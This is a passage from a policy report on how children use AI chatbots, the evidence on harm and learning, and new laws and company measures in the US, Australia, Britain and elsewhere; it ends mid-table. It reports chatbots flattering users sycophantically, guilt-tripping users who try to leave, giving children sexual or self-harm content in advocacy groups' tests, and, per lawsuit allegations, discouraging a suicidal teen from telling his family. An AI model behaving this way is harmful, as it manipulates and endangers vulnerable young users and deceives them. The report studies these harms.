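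## How young people use AI chatbots and what harm is known

Surveys now describe fairly well how children use chatbots, but the effects on children are much less clear, partly because the best experiments have mostly recruited adults. Both matter for any new law. For example, a rule aimed only at companion apps would miss many sensitive conversations if children confide in ordinary assistants instead.

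### Who uses chatbots, and for what

In the United States, 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds use chatbots and about three in ten do so every day, as Faverio and Sidoti (2025) reported for the Pew Research Center in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, also from Pew, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported that 57% of 1,458 teenagers had used chatbots to look for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

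Many children use AI chatbots before they are old enough to be allowed to. Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), an NPR report. But Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), an advocacy group's survey of 1,204 American children, found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used one. In Australia, *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), eSafety's survey of 1,950 children, found that 78% of 10- to 17-year-olds had used an AI assistant and 8% had used an app marketed as a companion. About 16% of those surveyed used one or the other at least daily. In Britain, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use some form of AI, according to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026).

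The surveys agree that schoolwork, information and entertainment are the main uses. They disagree about how many children go to AI with their feelings. The last column gives shares of all children, not only of those who use AI:

| Survey | Ages | Use AI | Have used it for support or company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | 64% (chatbots) | 12% (emotional support or advice) | McClain and colleagues |
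| US, March 2026 | 9–17 | 86% (any AI) | About 32% (feelings or personal problems) | Common Sense Media |
| Australia, early 2026 | 10–17 | 79% (assistants or companions) | About 17% (feelings or challenges) | Herbert and colleagues |
| UK, published May 2026 | 8–17 | 56% (any AI) | 11% (someone to talk to, or a friend) | Ofcom |

Much of the spread in these figures probably comes from how the survey questions are worded. A boy who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend has discussed a personal problem, but he may not think of it as emotional support. In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, the criminologist Sameer Hinduja (2026) reports much higher figures from a US study of teenagers who use conversational AI, 60% of whom turn to it for friendship and 49% for emotional support.

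The figures for AI companions vary even more. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 72% of American teenagers had tried one by 2025, nine times the Australian figure. eSafety counted only apps marketed as companions, such as Character.AI, while the American figure probably includes teenagers who treat ChatGPT as one. The Australian survey suggests that many children use assistants in a similar way. Half of those who had used an assistant had done so for a personal purpose, such as getting advice about their health or chatting about their interests. They make up about 39% of all children, nearly five times the share that had ever opened a companion app.

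Some groups of young people use companion apps more than others. In the Australian survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used one, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Among teenagers who were gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight, 27% had used one, compared with 8% of straight teenagers, though only 96 of the teenagers surveyed were not straight. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant.

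### Emotional dependence

Researchers worry about a cycle that might run like this:

1. A lonely teenager tells a chatbot about a problem late at night, when no friend is awake.
2. The chatbot replies at once and kindly, and the teenager feels better.
3. Next time, the teenager goes back to it instead of risking an awkward talk with a friend or parent.
4. Friendships weaken, the loneliness grows and the chatbot becomes harder to give up.

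*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research which found that long-term users of AI companions had often started because they were lonely, and that continued use could then isolate them further from people offline.

Surveys of children fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that lonely children use AI more and it does them no harm. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students in 21 American schools and school districts. Those who used AI for companionship or emotional support were lonelier, had poorer mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts. All the schools were enrolled in the charity's programmes, so they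 may not be typical. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that it can't show whether AI adds to the distress or distressed students turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects from preliminary data on middle school students that both happen.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who continued their AI companionship tended to have lower well-being, which seemed to be explained by less contact with other people. However, almost two-thirds of the participants dropped out before the second survey, and the study was not specifically about teenagers. People who stay with a companion for a year may also differ from others in ways the surveys did not measure.

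Randomised trials have found less harm. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial with 981 adults in 2025. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much time to spend, so this result is only a correlation. Both trials were short, and three or four weeks of assigned chats with a chatbot that participants did not choose may not produce the kind of attachment that worries parents.

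In an experiment reported in *I am here for you* (2025), 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 compared two versions of a chatbot conversation. In one, the chatbot talked like a friend, and in the other, it made clear that it was a machine. More children preferred the friendly version than the other one, and those who did tended to have weaker relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety. The experiment does not show how using such a chatbot affects children.

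Some companion apps also use emotional tactics when users try to leave. A team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined how popular companion apps responded to users' goodbyes. In roughly two in five cases, the chatbot tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted that it had more to say, or used another emotional tactic. In the team's experiments with adults, such replies kept people chatting for longer, often out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

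Common Sense Media also asked children how hard it would be to go without AI for a month. Of those who used AI, 20% said it would be somewhat or very hard, as did 42% of daily users. This is weak evidence of emotional dependence because children could also miss AI for help with homework. Discussions on the forum site Reddit are more relevant to emotional dependence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted those relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, ranging from comfort and role-play to lost friendships and trouble at school. People who post about overreliance are not typical users, so the study describes the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

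### Chatbots that agree too much

A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic. Chatbots become sycophantic partly because developers train them using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after deciding it was too flattering.

Suppose a 14-year-old writes that everybody at school hates her. A friend might remind her of last weekend's party, but a sycophantic chatbot would agree that it must be painful to have nobody. That reply confirms her belief, and her next message builds on it.

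Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated that chatbot more highly and trusted it more, so a company that trains on user ratings has an incentive to keep some of the flattery. The experiments measured adults' intentions shortly after a conversation, and nobody has shown the same effect in teenagers or over several months. Teenagers are probably susceptible too, though, because many are still learning how to handle a quarrel.

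### Sexual content, self-harm and long conversations

On Instagram, a moderator can remove a harmful video after the first few reports. A chatbot writes each reply for one user, so a report comes too late to protect the child who read it. The company has to rely on the model's training and automatic filters.

Two advocacy groups tested these defences in 2025 by posing as children:

- ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative spent 50 hours on Character.AI using accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes, and sexual exploitation or grooming was the most common kind.
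- The Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs in the voice of 13-year-olds, and sent them repeatedly to the model behind ChatGPT. Of 1,200 responses, 53% contained harmful content.

The testers were trying to get harmful answers, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary child meets such content. The second test mostly bypassed the ChatGPT app, which could have its own protections. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules. OpenAI has since released newer models, and Character.AI no longer offers under-18s open-ended chats. Still, the tests show that a child who went looking for this material in 2025 could often get it.

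Children's reports suggest that serious incidents affect a minority. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of those who had used a chatbot said it had shown or told them something not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult. Herbert and colleagues found that 20% of Australian children who used assistants or companions had had a potentially harmful interaction. The most common was feeling that the chatbot was trying to control them (13%), while 6% had received harmful advice and 5% of the teenagers had been shown pornography or had a sexual chat. In Hinduja's study, nearly half of teenage users reported a harmful experience, but the study also counted misinformation and dishonesty among the harms, which almost any regular user could have encountered.

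The Australian figures come from a survey that ended on 4 March 2026, five days before new Australian rules on harmful material took effect for AI services. Before the rules, age limits on some companion apps had little effect. The regulator, eSafety, had demanded information from four companies, which its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* names as the providers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. In March, eSafety said the companies had relied mainly on the age users declared at sign-up.

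Long conversations can also make chatbots less safe. A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far, up to a limit. After several hundred messages of despair or dark role-play, that history can influence the next reply more than the training that would have made the model refuse at the start. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. A test of one prompt and one reply would miss this, so Hinduja wants the law to require safety tests of long conversations.

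In October 2025, OpenAI said its newest model behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in the company's own difficult tests of long conversations. It also estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people a week, adults included. Even a small failure rate could therefore affect many people, though one bad reply does not necessarily lead to harm.

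### What the families allege

Most of what the public knows about the worst cases comes from lawsuits, which present one side's account. Megan Garcia brought the best-known case against Character.AI, over her son's suicide in 2024. Her complaint said that he had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, which had sexual conversations with him, and that he had withdrawn from his family. Parents in Colorado sued over the suicide of their 13-year-old daughter. A Texas family alleged that a chatbot had told their 17-year-old that it could understand why some children kill parents who limit their screen time.

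Character.AI and Google, which Garcia and other families had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle these cases and one in New York, so no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused the deaths. In May 2026, Pennsylvania announced a separate lawsuit that accuses Character.AI of presenting a chatbot as a licensed mental health professional, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026).

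The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They say their son first used ChatGPT for homework and over several months began to confide in it. They allege that it discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from telling his family and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

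The number of lawsuits is growing quickly. OpenAI faced 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from US states (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed several of the others, says that one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The group had already filed a dozen suits in California, where the courts have combined many of them into a single proceeding. The states accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. They are suing separately, and Florida had already sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

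These cases include a written record of what the product told the child, which research on social media rarely has. If the transcripts are accurate and complete, a court can see whether a chatbot encouraged a suicide. But the plaintiffs choose which passages to publish, and the transcripts can't show whether a child in such distress would have died anyway or how common such conversations are. The allegations cover a homework assistant as well as companion chatbots.

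### Learning with a chatbot, and without it

Much of learning happens when students recall a method, try it and find their mistakes. A student who asks a chatbot for the answer skips that effort, and because the homework is correct, the student and the teacher may not notice the missed learning.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and the rest had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI:

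| Practised with | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who used the ordinary chatbot did better in practice but learned less. Hints prevented most of this harm but didn't raise exam scores, even though students did much better in practice. The experiment covered only a few sessions in one subject at one school. Current models can explain mathematics far better than GPT-4 could, but that doesn't help students who only copy the answers.

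Supervised use has produced clearer gains. In Nigeria, a World Bank team offered secondary school students a six-week after-school programme in which they used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students outside the programme on a test of English, AI and digital skills, which is a large effect for six weeks. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional teaching time. The test's AI questions also favoured students who had just spent weeks using a chatbot.

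It is unclear how many children use chatbots in the harmful way. In the Pew survey, 10% of American teenagers said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 59% thought that students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. About half of all teenagers found chatbots at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork, and only 3% found them of little or no help. The Turkish experiment gives reason to distrust those ratings, because students there also did well in practice with the ordinary chatbot until it was taken away. In the Common Sense Media survey, 16% of children who used AI for homework said they had difficulty starting or finishing it without AI. Children who struggled to concentrate used AI for schoolwork more often, so some of the 16% would have had that difficulty anyway.

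### Support for teenagers who have nobody to ask

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 (19.2%) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025. Of those, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful and most had told nobody. The researchers warn that the helpfulness ratings may reflect flattery rather than good advice (HealthDay, *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots*, 2026). An earlier survey had put the share asking for such advice at about one in eight (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025).

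Many young people who use AI for their mental health have few alternatives. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of these, 65% said they had no one they trusted to confide in. Those whose parents had not helped when asked, or who didn't know that professional help was possible, were two to three times as likely to use AI this way. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that opposes a ban for minors, points out that 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. A teenager in one of these areas may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot.

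*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion briefly reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Nobody can verify these reports, but if even a few are true, they are evidence against a complete ban, just as the families' cases are evidence for one.

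The strongest result comes from Therabot, a generative AI therapist that Dartmouth College researchers tested in a 2025 trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, their symptoms had improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which doesn't happen when a teenager talks to ChatGPT. Among young people using ordinary AI tools, the benefit seems less reliable. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* found that relief was common but often did not last, and that experiences were worse when AI replaced care instead of adding to it.

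### How the evidence compares with that on social media

There is far more research on social media than on chatbots, and it goes back further. It includes pooled randomised trials and a study that followed Melbourne children for a decade. Most evidence on teenagers and chatbots comes from surveys that ask about AI use and mental health at the same time, so they can't show which came first. These surveys are about as informative as the weakest studies of social media. The chatbot trials that measured loneliness lasted weeks, and their results are too mixed to give an average effect.

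In other ways chatbots are easier to study. A trial in which individual teenagers stop using a product is a poor model of a social media ban, but it would be a much better model of a chatbot law, because a teenager who gives up a chatbot loses little if friends keep using theirs. Researchers can also test a chatbot directly, thousands of times, without involving a child. But companies replace their models every few months, so a ten-year study would mostly describe products that no longer exist.

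Amanda Third, the critic of Australia's ban, told Spichak that the data on chatbots "aren't in yet" but that she expects a similar picture to social media. She may be right about average effects, but those tell us less about the rare cases at the centre of the lawsuits. If a chatbot contributed to the death of one teenager in 100,000, a survey of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including such a teenager. To find out how often such deaths occur, researchers will need companies' records of dangerous conversations, matched with what happened to the users afterwards.

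## Restrictions on AI for minors so far

Legislators have begun regulating children's use of chatbots before researchers have worked out how often chatbots do serious harm. Australia has had rules in force since March 2026, and the governors of California and New York signed strict new laws in September and October. Most of these measures let children keep using chatbots but change how the chatbots behave, so they resemble feature restrictions more than Australia's social media ban.

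The measures fall into four types, though many laws combine several of them:

- Age bans keep anyone below a certain age from using a chatbot, or a particular kind of chatbot.
- Feature restrictions switch off functions such as memory or romantic role-play for minors.
- Time limits cap how long a minor can chat, or impose breaks.
- Duties to every user apply whatever the user's age. Typically, the company must disclose that the chatbot is AI and respond properly to suicidal talk.

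| Measure | Main type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companion law of 2025 | Duties to every user | In force since November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Duties to every user, with extra ones for known minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Australia, online safety codes | Age checks for harmful material | In force since March 2026 |
| New York, S9051B | Feature restrictions under 18 | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 |
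| California, SB 1119 | Feature restrictions and time limits under 18 | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Ban on sexualised chatbots and compulsory breaks under 18 | Announced; regulations to follow |
| United States, GUARD Act | Ban on AI companions under 18 | Bill in Congress |
| Manitoba, Canada | Age ban covering chatbots | Proposal |
| European Parliament | Age limit for AI companions | Non-binding resolution |

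### New York's list of unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The state Assembly had passed it unanimously in June (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026).

The law regulates "covered AI companions". The text of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines these as any generative AI system that people can write or talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The system doesn't have to be designed as a friend, so the definition includes general-purpose assistants.

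The bill lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Eleven are specific behaviours, and the twelfth lets the attorney general add others that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

| Concern | What the chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggest that it is human, alive or has feelings |
| | Imply a personal or professional relationship, or the role of an authority figure |
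| | Present opinions or emotional appeals as its own |
| | Deceive minors about being a machine |
| Holding attention | Flatter the user |
| | Ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions |
| | Use personal or health details from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago |
| | Put engagement ahead of its safeguards |
| Harmful content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse |
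| | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help |
| | Produce sexually explicit material |

The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but a company may offer the listed features only if it has also used an approved method to establish that the user is not a covered minor. It therefore has to treat users whose age it hasn't checked like children, so a 45-year-old who refuses an age check gets the restricted version. If a 15-year-old passes a proper check as an adult, the company doesn't break the law unless it knows the user is under 18.

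Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, companies can use any reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. A birthdate the user types in counts only if it indicates that they are a minor.

The law exempts bots that companies provide only for customer service, or only for efficiency, research or technical help, as long as they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally.

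A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT does not qualify for an exemption, because it will discuss almost anything. It could still explain photosynthesis to a 15-year-old or correct her essay, but it could not tell her that it cares about her or ask, unprompted, whether she is still upset about her friends. Read literally, the law would also stop it from playing Abraham Lincoln for a history project, since it would be presenting itself as a human character.

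The memory rule has a more worrying side effect, because the bill makes no exception for safety. If the same girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the assistant is not allowed to use that information on Wednesday. California's new law has a safety exception, since its definition of memory leaves out information needed to keep a child safe.

A **homework tutor** is a harder case, because the exemptions do not mention education. A tutor that answers only mathematics questions might count as research or technical help, but a court could easily disagree. Without an exemption, it could still give hints like those in the Turkish experiment, but it could not present itself as the student's teacher. It also might not be allowed to remember that the student struggled with fractions last week, if that counts as a matter "personal to the user". The Business Council, a New York business group, objected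 in May in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier draft would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools. The final definition still covers many of them.

The bill exempts a **shop's service bot** if it is "unable" to discuss anything except products, orders and accounts. A shop that connects a general-purpose model to its website and only instructs it to stay on topic may lose the exemption, because customers can often get such a model to discuss something else.

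Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. Penalties would be up to $25,000 per violation, and a court could also order a company to pay damages or to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The bill does not define what counts as one violation. If every flattering reply counted separately, 40 replies could cost a company $1 million, whereas one fine per child would matter little to a large developer.

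Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest on children's AI safety in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told AP that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "good question" is flattery if the question was ordinary, and a company that fears a fine might train its model to avoid praising children at all.

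### California's two laws

California started with a milder law, SB 243, which covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). It excludes bots used only for customer service, technical help or similar purposes, as well as video game characters that can't discuss anything outside the game. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

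Most of SB 243 protects users of every age. A company must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also have a protocol for suicidal talk that includes referring the user to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York had passed a law with similar duties earlier in 2025, but SB 243 was the first to add protections specifically for young people, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexual images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Few children probably chat for three hours without stopping, so few would see a reminder.

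Child safety groups thought the law had become too weak, and CalMatters (2025) reported that they withdrew their support after changes that won over a technology trade group. Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media instead backed *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it would amount to banning children from the technology. His concern was reasonable, because no company can guarantee that a language model will never do such things.

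In 2026 California legislators tried again, introducing two similar bills, one in each house (Bay City News, *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Newsom signed the Senate version, SB 1119, on 10 September. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI, which his parents are suing, supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

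GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. For users under 18, a chatbot must start with these settings, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day on all of the company's companion chatbots together

If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are. Parents can also block access entirely for a child under 16. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on ChatGPT and two more on a competing chatbot.

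The session limit may help with the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, which OpenAI has acknowledged. But a 16-year-old is allowed to reopen a stored conversation after the break, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. The chatbot would then be responding to the same long history as before, so the limit would work better if it also counted messages.

California also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from doing fourteen things with children. Several resemble the features New York treats as unsafe, including claiming to be conscious and encouraging children to hide their use from parents. Others are more specific, such as simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks or asking for gifts to keep the relationship going. California bans only "excessive" praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context, which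 is easier to apply than New York's ban on all flattery. The "reasonable measures" standard also allows for occasional failures.

Under the law, a chatbot company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked, if that would not endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. This is somewhat looser than Lecher's account, in which the company must alert parents. If the company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years. Those records could make it easier for families to reconstruct what a chatbot told their child.

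A company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's protections. Otherwise it must rely mainly on the age signals that another California law requires phone operating systems and app stores to provide. These signals are accurate only if the birthdate on the device is correct.

The law also requires companies to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent audits start by 2029, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each affected child if a breach was negligent and up to $15,000 if it was intentional. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

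SB 1119 seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes the earlier law's special duties towards minors, and that change has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 like most Californian legislation. The new protections don't start until 1 July. For six months, companies would have no duty under either law to remind children to take breaks, though the suicide protocol for all users would continue.

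### Australia's codes and Britain's plans

Australia regulates chatbots mainly by the material they produce. Industry groups drafted online safety codes on pornography, serious violence, suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and eSafety registered the last of them in September 2025. Since 9 March 2026, a service whose AI companion could produce such material has had to either block it or use age checks to keep it from children. When the codes were registered, the maximum penalty for a breach was A$49.5 million.

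The codes address the sexual conversations and harmful advice that children have reported, but not emotional dependence. An app that blocks explicit material can still offer a 12-year-old a virtual best friend who is always available. The Digital Duty of Care might cover that risk from late 2027.

The British government announced its first restrictions in June 2026, along with its social media ban. According to the law firm CMS (2026), Liz Kendall said Britain would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play. Other chatbots would have to switch off "intimate functionalities" for under-18s, and the government promised effective age checks to enforce the restrictions. The claim to be first is debatable because Australia's codes already required companies to keep sexual chatbot content from minors, though Britain would bar minors from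 role-play chatbots entirely.

In its July response to the consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added compulsory breaks for everyone under 18. After consulting experts, ministers will decide how long and how frequent the breaks should be. Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the consultation, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. Bots typically used for business or customer service will be exempt, but the government has left the detailed definitions to later regulations. It also acknowledged that a chatbot with a human persona can be useful under supervision, for example for practising a foreign language, whereas New York's law makes no allowance for such use.

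The government says it wants children to benefit from chatbots and has not proposed a general ban. It has kept the option of banning them from "certain chatbots" where other safeguards are not enough, mainly because of concern about harmful mental health advice. That could mean barring children from a service that poses as a therapist while still letting them use general-purpose assistants.

Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that two Acts passed in 2026 let ministers make further rules on chatbots' functions and age limits without another Act of Parliament. Regulations on breaks should follow by July 2027.

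The government is also working on a duty to protect both adults and children from illegal chatbot content, such as child sexual abuse material and encouragement of suicide. It opened a consultation on 8 December, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals would close the Online Safety Act's loophole for chatbots that only generate their own replies. Because of that loophole, Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images made by Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations should follow that year.

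In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues welcomed the government's attention to AI's risks but thought young people had bigger worries about AI than romantic chatbots. The surveys partly support them, since far more children use AI for schoolwork than for anything resembling a relationship.

### Proposals for an age ban

The main federal proposal in the United States is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. It would also require them to verify the age of every chatbot user, including adults, and to remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to AI. A company whose chatbot solicited sexual conduct from a minor or encouraged suicide could face a criminal fine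 of up to $100,000.

The bill defines a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The definition would almost certainly cover Character.AI, but ChatGPT is harder to classify because OpenAI sells it as an assistant while many teenagers use it as a confidant. Congress had not passed the bill by late October 2026, when AP described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Donald Trump has warned states against regulating AI, although the only US laws that restrict chatbots for minors in this way are state laws.

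The minimum age in Canada's federal Bill C-34 applies to social media accounts. Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, wants to go further and keep children off both social media and AI chatbots. His is the broadest of the proposals, because it would also cover the assistants that children use for homework. It would be simpler to explain than a limit on companion chatbots, and the province wouldn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion or an assistant. But children would lose the uses of AI they report most often.

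The European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on 26 November 2025 by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. It proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, as for social media, but parents could give permission for AI companions from age 13. Only the European Commission can formally propose an EU law.

### What companies have done themselves

Character.AI has imposed the strictest limits of any major companion app. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still create videos and stories with the app's characters. The company said it would identify minors using its own age-estimation model and an outside verification firm.

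This went further than any law then required, but the company was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and pressure from regulators. There is little public evidence of how many under-18s still get through. The ban also depends on recognising teenagers who signed up as adults, and a teenager who loses a favourite character can look for a similar one on an app with weaker safeguards. In January 2026 Meta said it would also suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version with parental controls, but left its general assistant available to them.

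OpenAI let teenagers keep using ChatGPT but tried to give them a safer version. Its terms set a minimum age of 13 and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off memory, voice mode or image generation. Parents can also receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents do not see the conversations, which gives teenagers some privacy but makes the alerts more important.

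The controls only work if the family sets them up and the teenager stays logged in. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. When he tested a conversation about suicide, the alert took about a day to arrive, which is far too long if the danger is immediate. One journalist's test can't show how well the system works in general, and OpenAI may have improved it since.

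OpenAI's age prediction, which it began rolling out in January 2026, is meant to protect teenagers whose parents have taken no steps to protect them. It infers age from signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. Users it classifies as under 18 get stricter limits on graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play and content about self-harm. If the prediction is uncertain, the system is supposed to default to the teenage version, and an adult placed there by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

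*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2026 that the model had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. The rate was probably higher for 17-year-olds than for 13-year-olds. OpenAI could reduce it by treating more users whose age is uncertain as teenagers, but this would annoy more adults. The model also has very little information about a new account like the one Fowler opened.

From January, New York's law requires an approved age check before a company can offer the restricted features. OpenAI's combination of prediction and document checks provides the choice of methods that the law requires. But the method must also "reasonably guard against circumvention", and the attorney general, and eventually the courts, may have to decide whether a model that mistakes one minor in eight for an adult meets this standard.

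## Whether the reasoning behind the bans carries over to AI

A social media ban makes sense only if several things are true at once. The product has to harm children in a way that families can't prevent one by one. A law has to say which services it covers, companies have to be able to tell who is under age, and somebody has to be responsible when they fail. Children also have to be able to live with what they lose. For AI, the answers are different for companion apps and general-purpose assistants:

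| What a ban needs | Social media | AI companion apps | General-purpose assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Modest on average | Severe cases, few long studies | Severe cases, and weaker learning when pupils copy |
| A collective trap | Strong | Weak | Competition for marks |
| A definable service | Disputed at the edges | Possible, but easy to contest | Very hard |
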